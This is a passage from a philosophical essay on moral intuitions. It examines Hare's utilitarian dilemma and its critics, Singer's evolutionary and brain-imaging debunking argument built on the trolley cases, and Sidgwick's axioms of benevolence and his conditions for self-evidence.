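Hare uses this to present his critics with a dilemma. If their example is realistic, the theory will match the common intuition once all the consequences are counted. If the example is fantastic, the two may well conflict, but we have no reason to trust an intuition that we acquired for ordinary life. Hare mocks the sheriff who knows, "do not ask me how", that nobody will discover the truth. He gives the same answer to Bernard Williams's case, in which shooting one innocent man would save nineteen others. Of course we hesitate, he says, because decent people are brought up to abhor killing the innocent, and a utilitarian would want them to be.

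Some critics of Hare accept much of this. In his review of *Moral Thinking* in the *London Review of Books*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel agreed that bizarre examples do not refute utilitarianism. He thought it much better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to weigh it case by case.

Munzer offers an example that may be realistic. Many Romans preferred watching gladiators kill each other to any other entertainment available, and he supposes that the gladiators did not much object. Hare answered that the Romans should have had chariot races or football, which can be just as exciting. Munzer doubts this. Football might have appealed to a Roman crowd no more than lawn bowls appeals to most of us, and changing people's tastes uses up resources that they would rather spend on something else. He admits that one would need to know a good deal of Roman social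 history to settle the matter. Hare could also point to further effects, such as what a taste for killing does to people outside the arena. But if he looks for further effects only when adding up preferences gives an answer that seems wrong, he is using moral intuition to check the calculation.

The other half of the dilemma rests on a comparison with seat belts. Hare supposes that belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase them in 5 per cent. It would be silly to stop wearing one because of the 5 per cent. This is a good argument about which habits to have, but everyone already agrees that the purpose of a seat belt is to prevent injury. McCloskey disputes the purpose that Hare assigns to moral habits. He is asking whether the archangel's verdict is correct, not whether sheriffs should be in the habit of framing people. Hare is entitled to dismiss our horror at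 that verdict only if he has some other reason to think that the archangel is using the right standard.

Critics also doubt that our moral feelings are what Hare describes. Nagel found it implausible that our repugnance at betraying a friend is just a product of useful training, since the reason against betrayal seems to lie in the friendship. Williams objected that a person cannot see a situation as his moral feelings present it while regarding those feelings as devices for satisfying preferences. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles of war all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a commander uses his principles as rules of thumb and drops them when they stop helping, whereas Hare wanted us to have moral principles that it hurts to break.

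### From changing places to adding up

Hare's standard comes from the logic of "ought", so he needs that logic to require adding up everyone's preferences. Nagel argued that it doesn't. He imagines a libertarian who objects to paying taxes to support poor single mothers, and who believes it would be wrong to tax others to feed him even if he were such a mother. The libertarian applies his principle regardless of who is in which role, and so does a socialist who disagrees with him. Ben, who thought it unjust to tax the inventor to help the disabled neighbour, can do the same as long as he accepts that the tax would still be unjust if he were the neighbour.

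Even someone who puts himself in everyone's place need not add up their preferences. Suppose a policy would frustrate one person's preference of strength 9 and satisfy a preference of strength 1 in each of ten others. The total favours the policy by 10 to 9. A person who imagines himself in all eleven positions might still reject it because one of them is so much worse than the rest, and he could reject it no matter who was in that position. The people in Rawls's original position reason in much the same way, and on his account they reject utilitarianism.

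In a passage that Munzer quotes, Hare says that equal preferences must count equally because universal principles cannot pick out individuals. This rules out giving my own preferences extra weight because they are mine. But the man who rejects the policy gives extra weight to a position because it is bad, which is a universal reason. Munzer also asks why preferences should be what matters. A religious person might judge an act by whether God can accept it, and this standard is universal too.

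Nagel concluded that Hare had smuggled a moral intuition into his account of language, namely that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of another. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had openly treated this principle as an axiom. Nagel thought the intuition respectable, but not everyone shares it, and those who reject it are not misusing words. According to Burgess-Jackson, Hare himself had acknowledged in a 1960 encyclopedia article that we cannot derive substantive moral conclusions from the meaning of moral words.

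### The fanatic and the amoralist

In 1963 Hare admitted that a fanatic could escape his argument. He used "fanatic" to mean someone so devoted to an ideal that he will sacrifice his own interests to it. If B is convinced that debtors deserve a hard time, he can sincerely say "Let me go to prison if I am ever in A's position". Price (2004), in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, quotes a correspondent of Hare's who connected his sense of how little one can argue with such people to his experiences in the war.

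From 1972 Hare tried to rule out this escape by treating ideals as preferences like any other. If creditor B's wish to see debtors suffer has strength 4 and debtor A's wish to stay out of prison has strength 9, then B gives his ideal more weight than it is due if he insists on prison, and Hare regards this as a kind of egoism. If B's wish has strength 20, the total favours prison, and a utilitarian has to agree with B. Hare thought such strong ideals possible but improbable. That guess is reasonable for one creditor but less so for a large population that hates a small minority, because many moderate preferences can outweigh a few very strong ones.

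Baron thinks that a fanatic can still escape Hare's argument. Someone can sensibly support compulsory vaccination knowing that he may be one of the few whom the vaccine harms, because he has weighed that risk against the benefits. A fanatic who wants heretics burned may refuse to weigh anything. He knows that he would object if he were a heretic, but he disregards the objection. Hare can rule this out only if knowing what he would want as a heretic already gives the fanatic a present preference against being burned in that case. Hare argues that it does, because "I" is partly prescriptive. To suppose that I am Napoleon at Waterloo is already to prescribe, other things being equal, that Napoleon should get what he wants. But a British officer could know how much Napoleon wanted to win, and imagine wanting it himself, without wishing him any success. Coetzee therefore argues that the preferences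 Hare wants us to treat as our own are not properly ours.

Hare did not claim to have an argument against the amoralist, who makes no moral judgments. He thought it an advantage that people can opt out of moral judgment, because it means that he has not derived an "ought" from facts alone. Munzer reports that Hare advised the amoralist that doing the right thing is not always in our interest, but that we have good selfish reasons for bringing people up with a wide range of moral principles.

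The concession is more awkward than it looks. Ben might offer to keep using "ought" for universal prescriptions, but without adding up preferences. Hare would say that Ben has changed the word's meaning and so is no longer asking his original question. But Ben wanted to know whether to support the tax, and if Hare's "ought" only tells him which policy satisfies the most preferences, Ben can ask why he should be guided by it.

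### Trusting our intuitions about language

Hare's procedure still relies on intuitions, but only about words. This is consistent with his objection to Rawls, in which he accepted that speakers are the authority on their own language. Burgess-Jackson reports that Hare compared philosophical discoveries about words to remembering, since we already know how to use the words and only have to bring this knowledge to mind.

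If speakers are the authority on what moral words mean, they can also show that Hare is wrong. Nagel pointed out that even most people who share Hare's moral views would not accuse someone who reasons differently of misusing the language. "Ought" also does not seem to entail an imperative. Price told Hare that "He ought to have got home by now" does not entail that he has got home, although "He must have got home by now" does. By analogy, "You ought to go" need not entail "Go". Price says this was the closest he ever came to troubling Hare. Hare held that "ought" aspires to the status of "must", and that we have to use it like "must" when we reason rigorously. That may be a good proposal for improving the language, but Hare then needs a reason to adopt it, and the way people actually speak does not provide one.

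Munzer doubts that we can separate intuitions about language from moral ones. Some moral commitments may be built into the words, and a person who finds it absurd to say that cruelty is right may be unable to tell whether his reaction comes from his knowledge of English or from his conscience.

Hare dismissed appeals to moral intuition as "argument from received opinion". Lenman replies that Hare could do without them because he was confident that logic and the facts would be enough. Those of us who lack that confidence, Lenman argues, can hardly argue about morality without trusting received opinion to some extent, by which he means considered judgments rather than gut reactions. Nagel thought that the foundations of ethics lie neither in analyzing moral concepts nor in putting our moral sentiments in order, but he admitted that he had no sound method for combining moral reasons that conflict.

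Hare could keep most of his method if he admitted that giving equal weight to everyone's preferences is a moral premise. B would still have to imagine being in A's place, and we would still have reason to distrust our feelings about a sheriff who cannot be found out. But O'Neil would then be right that Hare, too, starts from a substantive moral claim. Rawls would call that claim a considered judgment about a general principle, and would weigh it against our judgment that the sheriff must not frame the man. To stop the judgment about the sheriff from counting against the general claim, Hare would have to show that the claim has some authority the judgment lacks.

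## Singer's 2005 argument from evolution and brain imaging

A utilitarian who cannot show that his own starting point has special authority can try to undermine the judgment that conflicts with it. In 2005 Singer argued that many of our responses to particular cases are left over from human evolution, so it is unclear why a moral theory should respect them. In 1974 he had suspected that such judgments came largely from religion and custom, and in 2005 he still traced common attitudes to abortion, suicide and euthanasia to nearly 2,000 years of Christianity. By then he could also cite experiments, some of which used a philosophers' puzzle about a runaway trolley.

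### Switch, footbridge and loop

In the switch case, an empty trolley is heading for five people. You can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say you should. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger. You are too light to stop the trolley by jumping, but if you push him off, his body will stop it. Most people say you should not push him, although here too one person would die and five would live.

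Philippa Foot seems to have been the first philosopher to discuss such cases, in 1967. Judith Jarvis Thomson and many others then looked for a principle that would justify the two verdicts. One candidate, from Kant, is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means of saving the others, whereas the person on the side track merely happens to be in the way. The loop case is a counterexample to this principle. In it, the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if a very large stranger were not lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley uses his body to stop it, just as pushing him off the bridge would, yet most people think it right to throw the switch. Philosophers found counterexamples to other principles too. Singer thought they should stop looking for one that works, because he doubted that anything justifies the difference between the verdicts.

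### The argument

He does not set out his argument in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. People judge that it is wrong to push the stranger because the thought of pushing him sets off a quick emotional response.
2. We have this response because, for most of our evolutionary history, people could kill one another only at close quarters.
3. The feature that sets it off, close bodily violence, has no moral importance.
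4. So the response is no reason to think that pushing the stranger is worse than throwing the switch.
5. Our intuitions about other cases have similar origins.
6. So a moral theory need not match our intuitions about cases.

The second premise is part of a broader account of how morality evolved. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that a man loves his children more than his nephews and his nephews more than his cousins, and that our ideas of duty follow the same order. Singer adds that genes for such preferences spread because relatives share them. He also describes how monkeys pick parasites off one another and attack or scorn those that fail to return the favour. Human ideas of fairness, cheating and deserved punishment could have grown out of such exchanges. None of this makes it right to favour relatives or to punish cheats, and Singer says that nobody can read a moral direction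 into evolution.

Early humans killed by hitting, pushing, strangling or clubbing, so they evolved strong feelings about violence of this kind. People have been able to kill by throwing a railway switch for only a century or two, which is far too short a time to have affected our inherited feelings. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether someone was killed in a way that was already possible a million years ago.

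Singer makes a debunking argument, in which a belief deserves less trust because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Brandt had complained only that nobody had shown moral convictions to be credible, while Singer gives a reason to distrust some of them.

The first four steps undermine our horror of pushing people off bridges only as evidence that pushing is worse than throwing a switch when the results are the same. In ordinary life, the horror is still a good guide to wrongdoing, because people who push others off bridges are nearly always doing wrong. The steps also leave open whether we should change our verdict on pushing or our verdict on the switch. Singer would have us push the stranger, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five, although he might not praise a person capable of doing it. But a reader could also make the verdicts agree by refusing to throw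 the switch. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reports that Thomson herself concluded in 2008 that a bystander may not divert the trolley. To rule out that response, Singer needs his claim that five deaths are worse than one, which he calls a "rational intuition" and compares with Sidgwick's axioms.

Singer called the imaging findings "preliminary results, based on a limited amount of data", and asked what would follow if they were sound. He also wrote that these data "alone cannot prove any normative view right or wrong".

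### Does a moral theory have to explain our judgments?

Singer has another objection to Rawls that does not depend on experiments. Rawls had compared testing a moral theory to testing a scientific one, and Singer thinks the comparison is a mistake. A physicist wants to explain data about the world, so he may not discard an awkward measurement without explaining how the error arose. A moral theory is meant to establish what we ought to do. Explaining why we think as we do about moral questions is a different task, perhaps one for historians. A moral theory could therefore conflict with all our common intuitions and still be better than a rival that matched more of them.

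Singer is right that a moral theory does not have to explain people's opinions, but a detective does not have to explain what witnesses say either, and she still treats their statements as evidence. Someone who treats considered judgments as evidence can agree with Singer about the purpose of a moral theory and still think that a theory which contradicts most of them is probably false. So the contrast with science does not show that the judgments lack weight. To show that, Singer needs his debunking argument, which follows the scientific model quite closely. A physicist may discard a reading if she can say what was wrong with the instrument, and Singer claims to know what is wrong with our intuitions.

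### Julie and Mark

Singer relies first on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for the claim that moral judgments come from quick intuition. Haidt and two colleagues told people a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to make love while on holiday in France. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that brings them closer.

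When Haidt asks whether what the siblings did was all right, most people quickly say that it was wrong. Some mention inbreeding, and then remember the contraception. Others suggest that the siblings might get hurt, although the story makes clear that they did not. In the end many say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. Singer infers that the intuition produced the judgment, since people keep the judgment after withdrawing their reasons for it. He admits that one example would not show much, but says that Haidt had found the same pattern in many areas of morality, where people usually reason afterwards to defend a judgment they have already made.

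The story shows that people can be confident of a moral verdict they cannot defend, but not that they have no good reason for it. As Rawls's comparison with grammar suggests, people can follow a rule they cannot state. Some of the people Haidt asked may also have been objecting to the risk that Julie and Mark took. A man who drives home drunk has done something wrong even if he gets home safely, and most people would not change their minds about him on being told that nobody was hurt.

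### Greene's experiments

Joshua Greene was finishing a doctorate in philosophy at Princeton when he began to study what causes the trolley verdicts rather than what might justify them. He proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses strong emotion, but the thought of throwing a switch does not. He suggested that without that emotion to stop them, people judging the switch case fall back on the obvious principle of minimising harm.

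Greene and four colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, and reported the results in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). The students considered 60 dilemmas while in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. Each dilemma took up three screens of text, and the students had at most 46 seconds to read them and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

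Some dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as which of two coupons to use in a shop. The researchers classed the moral ones as personal or impersonal. A dilemma was personal if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. Pushing the stranger met these conditions, as did stealing one person's organs to save five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal dilemmas included a version of the switch case, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would cause more deaths than the alternatives.

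Three brain areas were more active when the students thought about personal dilemmas: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. Earlier studies had linked all three to emotion. Areas linked to working memory, which keeps information in mind while we use it, were less active, but the second experiment confirmed this for only some of them.

Greene also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would answer slowly, because they would have to overcome their emotional response. People are similarly slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. The second experiment seemed to confirm this prediction. For personal dilemmas, people took 6.8 seconds on average to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". The other dilemmas showed no significant difference.

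These times matter to Singer because he thinks the slow minority felt the same revulsion as everyone else but reasoned their way past it. If so, moral reasoning is not always an excuse for what we already feel, and a utilitarian can claim that reason supports their view.

In 2004 Greene, Nystrom and colleagues combined 32 new participants with the nine from the second experiment. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, they found that difficult personal dilemmas engaged brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. One of these regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people approved of the harmful act in a dilemma, such as smothering a crying baby whose noise will lead enemy soldiers to kill it and everyone else in hiding. Greene developed these results into a dual-process theory. As *Moral judgment as information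 processing* summarises it, intuitive emotion mainly drives judgments that reflect rights and duties, while controlled reasoning supports judgments that aim at the greater good.

### How the findings have fared

The difference in response times turned out to depend on how the researchers had averaged them. The personal dilemmas included some that hardly deserve the name. One asks whether you may push your hateful boss off a building to get him out of your life, and almost everybody quickly says no. Berker points out that such easy cases pull down the average time for "inappropriate" even if nobody has to overcome an emotion. Suppose 100 people answer one easy dilemma and one hard one, and that within each dilemma everyone takes the same time:

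| | Time per answer | "Appropriate" | "Inappropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful boss | 4 seconds | 3 people | 97 people |
| Hard dilemma | 7 seconds | 50 people | 50 people |
| Average time for each answer | | 6.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

These invented figures produce the published averages, even though the people who approve take no longer than those who disapprove in either dilemma. The right method is to compare the two answers within each dilemma and then average the differences. Berker reports that Greene and his colleagues admitted in 2008 that they found no reliable difference once they left out cases like the boss. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data and found that the data contradicted the prediction. Greene had also noted in 2001 that people were slow to approve of smothering the baby, although most did approve. But he was comparing them with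 people who had rejected the harm in other dilemmas, and smothering the baby may simply be a harder question.

Researchers have since tested the theory more directly, by hurrying people or giving them a second task. If utilitarian answers depend on slow reasoning, this should make them slower or less common. When Greene and his colleagues tried it in 2008, only the utilitarian answers took longer, and people gave just as many of them as before. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes several other studies in which people made fewer utilitarian choices when they had to remember patterns of dots or strings of digits, but it calls the question a matter of debate. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists further support, including evidence that people with more working memory favour utilitarian solutions, but also some contrary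 results.

*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, one of the larger tests of the theory, compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time and the other group 45.3 per cent. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment compared 143 people who were given an extra mental task with 168 who had none, and it also found no significant effect on their judgments.

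Singer also mentions patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, who can reason normally but often break moral and social rules. In a later study, six such patients approved of pushing the stranger and similar acts more often than other people did. This fits the view that emotion normally keeps us from approving of such acts, although critics replied that the damage also extended to a part of the brain that Greene had associated with utilitarian reasoning. Berker adds that such patients often make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which makes them awkward models for anyone who wants us to ignore our emotions.

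Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno did a simpler experiment in 2006, which Berker's survey also covers. People who had just watched a funny television clip were more willing to push the stranger than people who had watched a dull documentary, but the clip had no comparable effect on responses to the switch case. This supports Singer's first premise better than the scans do. Whether someone has just been laughing has no bearing on whether pushing is wrong, so part of what moves people in the footbridge case is not a reason for or against pushing.

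Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, reject most of the case for the dual-process theory. They object that researchers label the choice to save more people "utilitarian" and then treat it as proof of utilitarian reasoning, when a person might choose that way at random, by mistake, or because of some third kind of moral thinking. They also point out that the 2001 scans compared types of dilemma rather than types of answer, so they could not show that people who approved used a different part of the brain from people who refused.

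Quinlan and Cohen also object to inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region that takes part in many processes. Scientists now discuss the areas called "emotional" in 2001 as parts of the default mode network, which is often active when people are not doing any particular task and may also help them hold details in memory. When Greene and colleagues found in 2004 that activity in an area linked to emotion accompanied utilitarian answers, they kept the theory and said only that its simplest version was wrong. Quinlan and Cohen think that a theory that can accommodate such results cannot be refuted.

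These objections weaken Greene's theory more than Singer's first premise. Singer could give up the claim that utilitarian answers come from a separate reasoning process and still say that emotion explains why people won't push the stranger. The findings about the patients and the television clip give him some support. But he would lose his main evidence that people who approve of pushing have reasoned better than people who don't.

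### Where the moral premise comes from

Berker argues that even if Singer had been entirely right about the science, it would not have favoured utilitarian judgments over others. Coming from emotion does not make a judgment unreliable, because emotions may be one of our ways of noticing what matters. Calling emotional responses mental shortcuts does not show that they are unreliable either. Psychologists can call a shortcut in arithmetic or probability unreliable because they know the right answers independently, but people still disagree about the right answers in ethics. Berker also rejects the appeal to evolution, since evolution presumably shaped the judgments that utilitarians trust as well.

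Berker thinks the best argument available to Singer and Greene is that certain judgments respond to morally irrelevant features. They say that our refusal to push the stranger responds to how close and personal the violence is, and that this doesn't matter morally. That second claim is a moral judgment, not a result of brain imaging, and it looks very much like an intuition. Once we accept it, Berker argues, the argument is just as good without any mention of emotion, evolution or the brain.

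He also doubts that people are responding to closeness. The American philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Pushing the turntable would swing them out of danger but crush a bystander. This is about as close and personal as the footbridge case, and it meets Greene's three conditions, yet Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible. Greene later conceded that his conditions were "clearly wrong". Until someone finds the feature that people respond to, we can't say whether it is irrelevant. An opponent of utilitarianism can also argue that utilitarian judgments are unreliable because they ignore features that matter, such as the fact that the one and the five are separate people.

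Singer could accept part of this. He said himself that the data need a normative argument to go with them, so Berker does not refute him by finding a moral premise. Singer's opponents also accept that premise. Berker writes that no reasonable philosopher would attach moral importance to whether one harms someone with bare hands or from a distance. If experiments showed that people refuse to push only because pushing involves bare hands, a defender of the common verdict would have to give it up on her own principles. She could hardly have discovered this by reflection alone, since people are poor judges of what triggers their feelings. Singer and Greene would therefore need the experiments, though not the brain scans. They could change one detail of the story at a time and see when people change their minds.

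In 2009, Greene and his colleagues concluded that people object most when the agent both intends the harm and inflicts it with the force of his own muscles. The use of muscles may be morally irrelevant, but criminal courts and many moral philosophers think intent matters a great deal. So even on Greene's account, people seem to be responding partly to something that may be morally important. Berker notes the further difficulty that people who doubted that pushing the man would save the five were more likely to condemn it, and a utilitarian would share their hesitation.

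If Singer relies on a premise that everyone accepts on reflection, he is using the kind of judgment he set out to distrust. "It does not matter whether you kill with your hands or with a lever" is a general moral claim that careful people hold with confidence. Rawls would call it a considered judgment. Using it to correct a verdict about the footbridge case is the sort of revision Rawls had allowed since 1951. Singer accepts that wide reflective equilibrium could include his argument, but he thinks the method would then have very little content.

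### Considered judgments

Most of Singer's evidence is about quick answers. Greene's students had less than a minute to read and respond to each dilemma. Rawls excludes judgments that people make when they are upset, so if the footbridge dilemma upsets people, as Greene thinks, Rawls already had a reason to discount their first reactions.

Many philosophers have thought about the footbridge for years and still would not push. Singer can reply that reflection has only supplied them with excuses, as it did for the people who condemned Julie and Mark. Rawls's filter would not remove such judgments, because it screens for the conditions in which a person judges and not for where the judgment came from. A bias that everyone inherited through evolution would affect a calm and well-informed reader too. Widespread agreement would not remove the suspicion of bias because, as Singer points out, people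 everywhere may share an intuition simply because they share an evolutionary past. The experiment on time pressure doesn't settle the matter, since people who had to wait judged much as hurried people did. Their verdicts were not just the result of haste, but waiting did not obviously improve them either.

So passing Rawls's filter does not make a judgment safe from debunking. Singer still has to debunk each kind of judgment separately, because explaining one kind does not explain the rest. He generalizes too quickly from the footbridge case to our moral intuitions as a whole. A horror of close violence cannot explain why we condemn the sheriff, who need not touch the man he frames. We are not dumbfounded by the case either, since we can say exactly what is wrong: the man will be punished for something he did not do.

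Singer might use his account of reciprocity to explain the judgment that it is wrong to punish an innocent man. On this account, our ancestors punished cheats and we inherited their sense of who deserves punishment, so we object when a court punishes someone who has cheated nobody. This may well be true. But we are then responding to the man's innocence, and to complete the debunking argument Singer would have to add that innocence has no moral importance in itself. Almost everyone agrees that killing with bare hands is no worse than killing with a lever, but McCloskey and the utilitarians disagree about whether the man's innocence matters in itself.

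## Sidgwick's axioms and whether they survive Singer's own argument

A utilitarian who rejects the verdict on the sheriff because of where it came from must still start from some moral claim and explain why the same objection does not apply to it. Singer starts from claims he found in Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Rawls gives considered judgments some initial trust, but in his 1974 article Singer asked why we should not assume the opposite, that all our judgments about particular cases probably come from dead religions and outdated customs. We would then do best to forget them and begin again from whatever comes closest to a self-evident axiom, a general moral proposition that seems evident to reason on reflection.

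### Four conditions for self-evidence

Sidgwick lists four conditions, beyond a feeling of certainty, that a proposition must meet before we can fully rely on it as self-evident. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and it must be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident. Finally, it must not be denied by anyone whose judgment we have as much reason to trust as our own. The reason is that truth is the same for every mind, so when two people's judgments conflict, at least one is wrong.

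Sidgwick's test requires careful reflection, which is meant to expose strong feelings that pass for insights and opinions so familiar that nobody questions them. He compares moral rules with the codes of honour and etiquette. A well-bred Victorian sees at a glance what is polite, as clearly as he sees what is right, and wants no further reason for doing it. He has to think before he realises that the final authority on politeness is the custom of polite society. Other people's morality plainly contains rules that rest only on custom, so Sidgwick suspects that ours does too. Singer's distrust of inherited rules is therefore already part of Sidgwick's test.

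Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, notes that if reflection establishes that a proposition is self-evident, Sidgwick's other conditions seem unnecessary. He suggests that reflection establishes only that the proposition really strikes you as evident, and is not merely pleasant or familiar. It may still be false, just as a line may look bent without being bent. The other conditions guard against this, so even an axiom is open to correction.

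Sidgwick argues over many chapters that the rules of common-sense morality fail. Everyone agrees that you ought to keep your promises, but only while the rule is left vague. People disagree, for example, about whether a promise still binds you when circumstances have changed completely since you made it and the person you made it to has died and cannot release you. We can add exceptions until the rule is precise, but then it no longer looks self-evident, and people no longer agree on it.

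### From the axioms to utilitarianism

Sidgwick thinks a few more abstract principles do better. His axiom of justice is what Hare later called universalizability, the rule that like cases get like judgments. His axiom of prudence is that a later time in your life matters as much as the present, apart from the greater uncertainty of the future. He words his axioms carefully to avoid what he calls "sham-axioms", which look certain only because they are tautologies. The maxim that one ought to aim at one's own good is a sham-axiom if "good" just means "what one ought to aim at".

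The axiom of benevolence takes him most of the way to utilitarianism. Put together from several chapters, the argument runs:

1. One person's good consists of the goods at different times of his life, and universal good consists in the same way of the goods of all sentient beings.
2. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's.
3. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not only at a part of it.
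4. So each of us ought to care about anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, or he is less sure of recognising or achieving it.
5. Happiness is the only thing that is good in itself.
6. No other self-evident principle limits or overrides the duty in step 4.
7. So we ought to do whatever produces the most happiness in total.

Sidgwick calls the second and third steps rational intuitions and infers the fourth from them. Suppose you can spend Saturday at the sea, which would bring you 5 units of happiness, or help a neighbour move house, which would bring her 6. The second step implies that helping her has the better result from the point of view of the universe. An egoist can accept this and ask why he should take up that point of view. The third step answers his question, but he can reject that step too. Sidgwick admits that no argument will move an egoist who claims only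 that he ought to pursue his own happiness, and never that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe.

The first step also assumes that different people's goods can be added together. The man who refused to frustrate one person's very strong preference for the sake of ten people's weak ones did not think that anyone mattered more than anyone else, but he refused to add their preferences together. Sidgwick justifies addition by treating everyone's good as parts of a single quantity and holding that it is irrational to care more about one part of a whole than another. Hurka objects that this depends on which whole we choose. Your pleasures are part of a whole that also includes your pains, but nobody concludes that you should promote both. We must therefore already know which wholes matter, which is what the axioms were supposed to establish.

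The fifth step is the premise that "Universal Good" is "Universal Happiness", which Sidgwick says the argument needs to be complete. John Stuart Mill had argued that because each person desires his own happiness, the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick replies that these separate desires do not add up to a desire in anybody for the happiness of all. He also denies that people desire only pleasure.

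Sidgwick makes two appeals to support his view that happiness is the ultimate good. He first asks the reader to sit down "in a cool hour" and consider whether anything is worth having apart from its effect on someone's consciousness. He then compares his own answer, that nothing is, with ordinary judgments. He says that people honour a branch of knowledge roughly in proportion to its usefulness, and that both sides of the vivisection debate argue in terms of benefit and suffering. He concedes that the second appeal cannot be conclusive, because some cultivated people value knowledge and art for their own sake. Singer, for most of his career, took the good to be the satisfaction of preferences rather than happiness. The axiom of benevolence is equally compatible with both views, so it gives no reason to prefer either, and Sidgwick's own case for happiness relies partly on what people commonly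 judge.

### What Sidgwick wanted from common sense

Rawls thought that Sidgwick practised something like reflective equilibrium, and there is evidence for this. Sidgwick examines common-sense morality at great length and then shows that utilitarianism supports most of its rules and settles conflicts between them. He even writes that people will always test a philosopher's premises by asking whether they can accept what follows from them.

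Singer replied in 1974 that Sidgwick appeals to common sense to persuade people who already believe in it, not to confirm the axioms. Sidgwick's chapter on the "proof" of utilitarianism supports this reading well. He asks how anyone could prove the theory to someone who holds other moral principles. An argument that ignores those principles is not addressed to that person, but one that relies on them fully can't end by overruling them. Sidgwick therefore says the utilitarian should grant those principles some validity and show that they need a wider principle to complete them.

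*Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010) illustrates this with an exchange between Zelda and Amy. Zelda believes that we should avoid causing pain to rational beings. Amy asks why the badness of pain should depend on whether the being in pain is rational. Zelda can think of no reason, and comes to believe that we should avoid causing any pain. She reached the wider principle from the narrower one, but she now thinks the wider principle justifies the narrower one.

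Singer did not always keep to this reading. Skelton quotes another passage of the 1974 article in which Singer says that comparison with common-sense morality may "support our intuitions to some extent", and one in which he calls it an important check on what seems self-evident. If it is a check, a clash with common sense counts against an axiom, which is roughly what Rawls wanted. Skelton himself gives common sense no weight as evidence.

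David Brink, another interpreter of Sidgwick, took the opposite view in 1994. Skelton reports that Brink reads the proof as an argument from coherence and suspects that Sidgwick was confused, because there seems to be no need to show that utilitarianism agrees with common sense if the axioms already justify it. Skelton answers that Sidgwick is careful not to derive his first principle from common sense, since then common sense would be the real first principle. A philosopher arguing from coherence would have no reason to be so careful.

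Skelton seems right about the proof, but his reading fits less well with the argument about happiness, where Sidgwick offers the ordinary judgments of mankind as a second, independent argument. The remark about acceptable conclusions fits either reading. Sidgwick adds that a philosopher who flagrantly contradicts common opinion is likely to have his method "declared invalid", but he may just be reporting how people treat philosophers.

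The dispute matters less than it did in 1974, because Singer later accepted that Sidgwick's method is compatible with wide reflective equilibrium. Someone who weighs every relevant argument might find one that discredits all his ordinary moral judgments and leaves him with only the axioms. Singer complained that a method wide enough to allow this excludes nothing. Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, replies that it still excludes anyone who puts some belief permanently beyond question, as Descartes seems to have done. Sidgwick did not do this, so he and Rawls agree that every moral belief is open to revision, though they differ over which beliefs deserve trust in the meantime.

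### Do the axioms meet the conditions?

Hurka thinks Sidgwick tested other people's principles severely and his own hardly at all. His criticism relies on W. D. Ross's 1930 idea of a prima facie duty, which holds other things being equal but can give way to a weightier one. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across the victims of an accident on the way, you ought to stop and help. But the promise still has some force, because you should feel some regret at breaking it and may owe your friend something. Both duties can apply even when you can't fulfil both, so Sidgwick was wrong to treat such conflicts as proof that the rules of common sense are inconsistent.

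Ross's idea gives two versions of the axiom of benevolence. In the weak version, we ought to produce more good rather than less, whoever gets it, other things being equal. In the strong version, which utilitarianism needs, we ought always to do so. Hurka argues that Sidgwick shifts between the two. When Sidgwick claims that others agree with him, he names only Kant and the English clergyman Samuel Clarke, and Kant accepted only the weak version. Kant thought we should help others, but he did not think that benevolence permits us to lie or kill.

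In *Utilitarian Practical Ethics*, Skelton describes how agreement on Sidgwick's axiom shrinks as the axiom is made more precise. Ross, G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall can all accept that a rational being ought to aim at good generally. Ross disagrees if we add that he ought never to aim at anything else. Moore and Rashdall disagree if we say that the good is happiness, because they thought that other things were good as well. Even people who agree on happiness may define pleasure differently, as Sidgwick himself does in different places. Sidgwick said that common-sense rules lose agreement in the same way when anyone tries to make them precise.

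McCloskey can accept the weak axiom without changing his mind about the sheriff. He can agree that six deaths are worse than one, and that this is a reason to frame the innocent man, but he thinks there is a weightier reason not to. Only the strong axiom contradicts his view, and he denies it. So Singer cannot use wide agreement on the weak axiom to support the strong one.

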